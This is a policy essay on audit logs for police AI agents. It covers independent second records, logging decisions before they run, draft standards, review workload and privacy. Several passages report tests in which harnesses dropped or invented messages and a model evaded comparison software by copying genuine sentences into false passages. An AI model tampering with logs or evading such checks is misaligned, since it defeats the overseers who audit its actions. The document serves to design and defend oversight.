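The approver field is easy to get wrong. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a firm's agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in the agent's chat window. The agent logs the click, which shows only that somebody using that account confirmed something. But the firm's policy requires a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, and the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one.

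A sergeant's approval of a detective's task would be equally weak evidence if the log didn't show which searches it covered. One approval can cover a list of plates or a stated limit, such as "owner lookups for up to 20 vans seen near these addresses," and the database can then reject the twenty-first lookup. If the sergeant had to approve 40 searches one at a time, approving them would soon become a reflex.

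When an agent passes part of a task to other agents, the log should have an entry for each handover showing what the next agent was allowed to do. Otherwise, the log could show that a sub-agent opened a record but not which agent had asked it to.

It's less clear whether to keep the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and versions, it can contain private information, and a supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. For police use, there is a case for keeping any reasoning the system displays to the officer, since it may have influenced an arrest. The log should label an agent's explanation for a search as written by the agent, so that nobody mistakes it for the officer's reason.

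### A second record from the database

An agent runs inside a program, called a harness, that passes its tool calls to other systems and records what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 widely used agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. If the harness leaves something out, a reader has nothing to compare the record with.

A harness can leave messages out of its log without anybody intending it. The SWE-agent harness accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected them, asked for a single call, and saved neither the model's message nor its own rejection. It lost tool calls this way in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. In a separate test, the researchers made another harness omit or invent a message in each of 28 runs. Its hash chain passed verification every time, because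 the log had not changed since the harness wrote it.

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the harness, covering the messages to and from the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Software checked each record against the other, using rules fixed before the runs. It found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records, though it found real gaps in 15 of them.

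The software was less accurate in an earlier round. It caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers told it to ignore some harmless differences. A police department will probably need a similar period of adjustment.

For police searches, the databases are the natural choice to keep a second log. The plate-reader system, the vehicle registry and the arrest database would each log every search they answer, with its task number. Software could then compare these entries with the agent's log.

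| Agent's log | Database's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | A search | The agent's software dropped the entry, or another program used the account |
| A search | No entry | The search never reached the database, or the database failed to log it |
| A search for one plate | A search for another | A software fault, or somebody changed an entry |
| No entry | No entry | No search took place, or both systems missed it |

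Zhao proves that this second record is necessary under a simple model. Suppose an agent's log is the same for two months. In one month, the agent ran only the searches in the log, all of them lawful. In the other, it also ran an unlawful search and left it out. An auditor who reads only that log can't tell the months apart and so can never properly conclude that every search was lawful. Disproving that every search was lawful is easier, since finding one unlawful search is enough.

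The database should record each search and a hash of the results it returns. In another test by Dai and colleagues, a harness changed a failed software test into a passed one before the model saw it. The model then worked from the false result, which also appeared in the log of its messages. The researchers detected the change because their second record also included the test program's own output code. A police agent's software could likewise garble an arrest record before the model read it, and only the database's own log could show what the database had sent.

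The two records have to come from organizations that don't answer to the same people, so a department that used a Flock agent on Flock's cameras would need a record from another organization. It could send every search through a gateway run by a state auditor or court system. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their proposal fails if a database's operator refuses to record what happened, or if everyone involved colludes. The FBI's filter shows a more ordinary failure, in which the database's designers may not count something as a search.

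### Recording a search before it runs

A log can also lose entries in a crash. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether an agent's tool call may run. The system saves each decision to a database before answering the agent, and doesn't give permission if it can't save. Over 70 runs, Shaw crashed, froze or cut off parts of the system while sending it about 156,000 requests. Every decision that reached the agent's side was in the log.

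For comparison, Shaw switched the database to a faster setting that confirms an entry before writing it to disk. Crashes then erased seven decisions that had already been sent out, and the hash chains still passed verification because the crashes had only shortened them.

Police agents should follow the stricter rule and refuse to search when the log isn't working, except in an emergency such as a kidnapping. Shaw's system has an option for this exception that lets the call go ahead and saves a marker on the agent's computer showing that the call ran without a decision. A supervisor could review every such marker the next day.

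In the test, the log contained 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and more than 4,500 for requests whose answers came too late for the agent to use. An entry showing that the system allowed a search therefore doesn't prove that the search ran. Auditors could check the database's own entry to find out whether it did.

### What the draft standards leave out

Agencies can't yet buy an agent that meets a finished standard for this kind of logging. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF to set up a working group on auditing agents in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. According to Shaw, the IETF still hadn't done so by November. Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposed architecture is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and it expires in March 2027.

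A more advanced IETF draft, known as AIMS, has the backing of a working group. A related draft on the IETF site lists its minimum contents for an audit record:

- the agent's identity
- the person or organization it acts for
- the database or tool
- the action requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time and a number for linking entries
- the security state of the agent
- any later withdrawal of permission

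Zhao points out that the list omits the details that determine an action's effect. An email agent's log could meet the minimum without showing the recipient. By the same reasoning, a police AI agent's log could show that the agent looked up a license plate without showing which one, so an auditor couldn't use the log to detect stalking.

Other IETF drafts would fill some of these gaps. A later version of the related draft would keep a signed record of the exact request that somebody authorized, paired with a record of what the agent sent. A third proposal would give the evidence to an outside party, because operators can change logs they control.

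The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has offered less so far. Its July 2026 draft on AI documentation, NIST AI 300-1, covers models and datasets and leaves whole systems to future work. Zhao notes that the draft therefore has no defined place to describe an approval step, and has asked NIST to add a question about what decides whether a model's proposed action takes effect.

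An agency that buys an agent should write the log fields it needs into the contract until the standards cover them. It should also require the right to export both records, so that it keeps the log if it changes suppliers.

### Forty searches in one task

Suppose a detective investigating four thefts of tools from building sites asks an agent to find vans seen near at least two of the sites and check whether their owners have theft convictions. The detective then adds, "Include this plate too." The agent runs 40 searches.

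| Field | Task record |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The detective's request, word for word |
| Legal authority | An open theft case, with its case code |
| Approver | None, because department policy doesn't require one for this kind of task |
| Tool calls | 4 plate-reader searches, 18 owner lookups and 18 criminal history checks |
| Source of the plates | 17 from the plate-reader results, 1 from the instruction |
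| Refused searches | 1 criminal history check, because a court had sealed the record |
| Comparison with the databases | All 40 entries match |
| Agent's answer | Two owners with theft convictions |
| Human decision | The detective interviewed one of them |

To someone reading the entries one by one, all 18 owner lookups would look the same. In the task record, one plate stands out because the detective supplied it. There may be a good reason, such as a witness who noted the number, or the car may belong to the detective's former partner. A reviewer can ask the detective why they supplied that plate.

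If the department has 200 officers and each makes five requests a day, that comes to 1,000 tasks and 40,000 entries. At 2 kilobytes each, the entries take up 80 megabytes a day, or about 29 gigabytes a year.

The second record adds to this. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the outside record was 2.78 times the size of the harness's own record as the researchers stored it, and 1.08 times at a minimum. At the higher figure, the two records together would take up about 300 megabytes a day, or 110 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

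Most of the effort goes into reading the log. At a minute per entry, one day's log would take 667 hours to read. If software instead flags 30 tasks a day and a reviewer adds 20 at random, reviewing them at five minutes each would take a little over four hours and cover 5% of the tasks, including the 2,000 searches in them. In the same time, a reviewer reading single entries would cover 250 searches, or 0.6% of the log, without seeing how they fit together.

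A task record also gives the software better signs of misuse to look for:

- a plate or name that came from the officer and appears nowhere in the case file
- a refused request that succeeds minutes later with different wording
- a task that opens far more people's records than similar tasks do
- a search that appears in only one of the two records

Reviewing random tasks adds only a little protection. If an officer made ten improper requests a year without triggering a flag, the chance that a reviewer would see any of them would be slightly under one in five.

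### Access for each reader

Different users would need different versions of this log. A defense lawyer needs every detail of one case, while a journalist needs to compare thousands of cases without learning who the suspects are. The access rules below are mostly inferences from the police cases, but several of the tools they rely on come from published proposals.

| Reader | What they can open | Main limit |
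|---|---|---|
| Courts and both sides in a case | The full record of every task in that case, under seal if necessary | Nothing from other cases |
| Inspectors | Every entry in both records, through their own search tool | The system logs the inspectors' searches too |
| Journalists and the public | Totals at once, and redacted task records after a delay | Codes replace names and plates |
| People searched | Searches of their own records, once disclosure is safe | An independent reviewer can extend the delay |

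A court needs the log entries for every task in the case, including tasks that produced nothing. If a detective asked an agent five times who had committed a robbery and it named the defendant only on the fifth attempt, the first four answers could help the defense. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a system that encrypts each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets only those three keys and can't read the other entries.

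The system calculates the keys for a batch of entries from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key can open the whole batch. An independent body should therefore hold the batch keys, and a judge should order the release of individual keys.

Inspectors should be able to search the log themselves, unlike the lawyers who review the FBI's searches. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest a standard search tool that would let an auditor find records by person, agent, database or time. Inspectors should also get each database's entries directly from that database, because an agency that supplied both sets of records could edit them to match.

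The most useful totals for journalists would be the numbers of tasks, searches, people affected, refusals and mismatches for each agency and offense type, and the inspectors should calculate them. Task records could be released after a few months, with each officer and each plate given its own code that stays the same throughout. An officer's instruction is the most revealing part of the record. It is also the hardest to redact because it may name a witness, so a person would have to check it before release.

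Agents make it much harder to notify the people whose records they search. The theft task involved the owners of 18 vehicles. If every task involved that many, the department would have to send up to 18,000 notices a day. An online service like Estonia's data tracker would be more practical, because people could check for themselves. The police could then send individual notices only to people they stopped, questioned or arrested because of an agent's answer. If the police delay telling someone about a search, the delay should have an end date.

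### Secrecy and theft

Police will object that a log this detailed could ruin an investigation. This is a real danger because a suspect could learn from one task record what the detectives know and plan to do next. Delays and sealed records deal with most of it, but some information can escape even from a log whose contents are encrypted. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that other organizations can tell from a shared task number that a task exists, roughly how big it is and which agents took part.

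A clerk at a vehicle registry might notice 300 lookups under one task number and guess that a large operation is under way. The system could give each database a different number for the same task and let only the inspectors match them.

Theft is a more serious problem. A criminal group that stole the log would learn whom the police suspect, who has talked to them and which cars they are watching. Recording only hashes of the results keeps the log from becoming a copy of every database the agent has searched. Using separate encryption keys, and storing them apart from the entries, limits what a thief can read. But somebody has to be able to read the instructions, which may be the most valuable part of the log to a thief.

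Nian and colleagues say they have not worked out which privacy protections would still leave auditors enough detail. One reasonable compromise is to delete the text of an instruction some years after the case and all appeals have ended, and keep only its hash and the counts.

A department that keeps no such log isn't necessarily safer from theft, because the agent's supplier may still hold officers' conversations with the agent in a form designed for fixing software faults rather than protecting informants.

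### Cost and caution

Logging would barely slow the agent down. Nian and colleagues measured a program that checks each tool call against a policy and signs a record of it. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. At the median rate, 40 searches would take a third of a second longer, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

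Capacity shouldn't be a problem for a department of this size either. On a laptop, Shaw's stricter system handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one organization, so it could process the day's 40,000 decisions in under 12 minutes. A state or national agency would need a faster system.

Blocking searches by mistake could be a bigger burden than recording them. The program that Nian and colleagues tested stopped all 48 attempted attacks, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would hold up about 480 of the department's legitimate searches every day. These results come from the researchers' own software and a small set of examples, so the rate for police searches could be quite different. It would still make sense to log everything and block only searches that clearly break a rule.

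The largest costs would probably be staff and updates to old databases. A reviewer working four hours a day is a modest expense for a department with 200 officers. Changing a decades-old state registry to accept task numbers might be expensive, but the state would pay for it only once, and every department could then use it.

Officers may also become too cautious, as some FBI witnesses feared when they spoke of "audit fatigue." AI agents could reduce this problem, because the software would fill in most of the record and the officer would write one instruction instead of 40 reasons. Officers who know that others will read their instructions may word them carefully, as surveillance centers have already advised them to do with the reason field.

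But a vague request makes an agent less useful, because the agent has to be told what to look for. A plate-reader search works just as well if the officer types "investigation" in the reason field. An officer can still hide the motive for a request to an agent, but it's harder to hide what the request was.

### AI reviewers for AI agents

With 1,000 tasks a day, departments will be tempted to have another AI system read the log. Dai and colleagues tested how well three AI models could detect a careful alteration from the harness's record alone. Three people also read each record, and the researchers took their majority view.

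| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People | 37% | 10% |

The people did worse than the better models, so the results don't support relying on human readers either. The models were also too confident, overstating the share of their evidence that had independent support by 18 to 55 percentage points. Newer models may do better, but no reader can find a search that left no trace in the only record available.

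Comparing two records is simpler and doesn't need an AI model, but the comparison software has to withstand people who know how it works. When the researchers gave a model the rules and asked it to get false passages past the software, it succeeded 35 times by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record. After a one-line fix, the model failed in all 50 attempts.

This software can find missing and altered entries, but it can't tell whether a search was proper. An AI reviewer could help with that by summarizing tasks and suggesting which ones a person should read first. If it misses a stalker, a person may still find the case in the random sample. Letting the AI clear tasks so that nobody looks at them again would be much riskier, especially if the reviewer and the agent use the same model and are likely to make the same mistakes.

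Departments should also be careful with suppliers' accuracy figures. Zhao describes a benchmark for spotting agents that have more access than they need. A set of rules based on OWASP's guidance scored 0.654 out of 1 overall, only slightly above the 0.601 scored by flagging every agent. A department choosing an AI reviewer could make the same comparison on its own log, using tasks that investigators have already judged.
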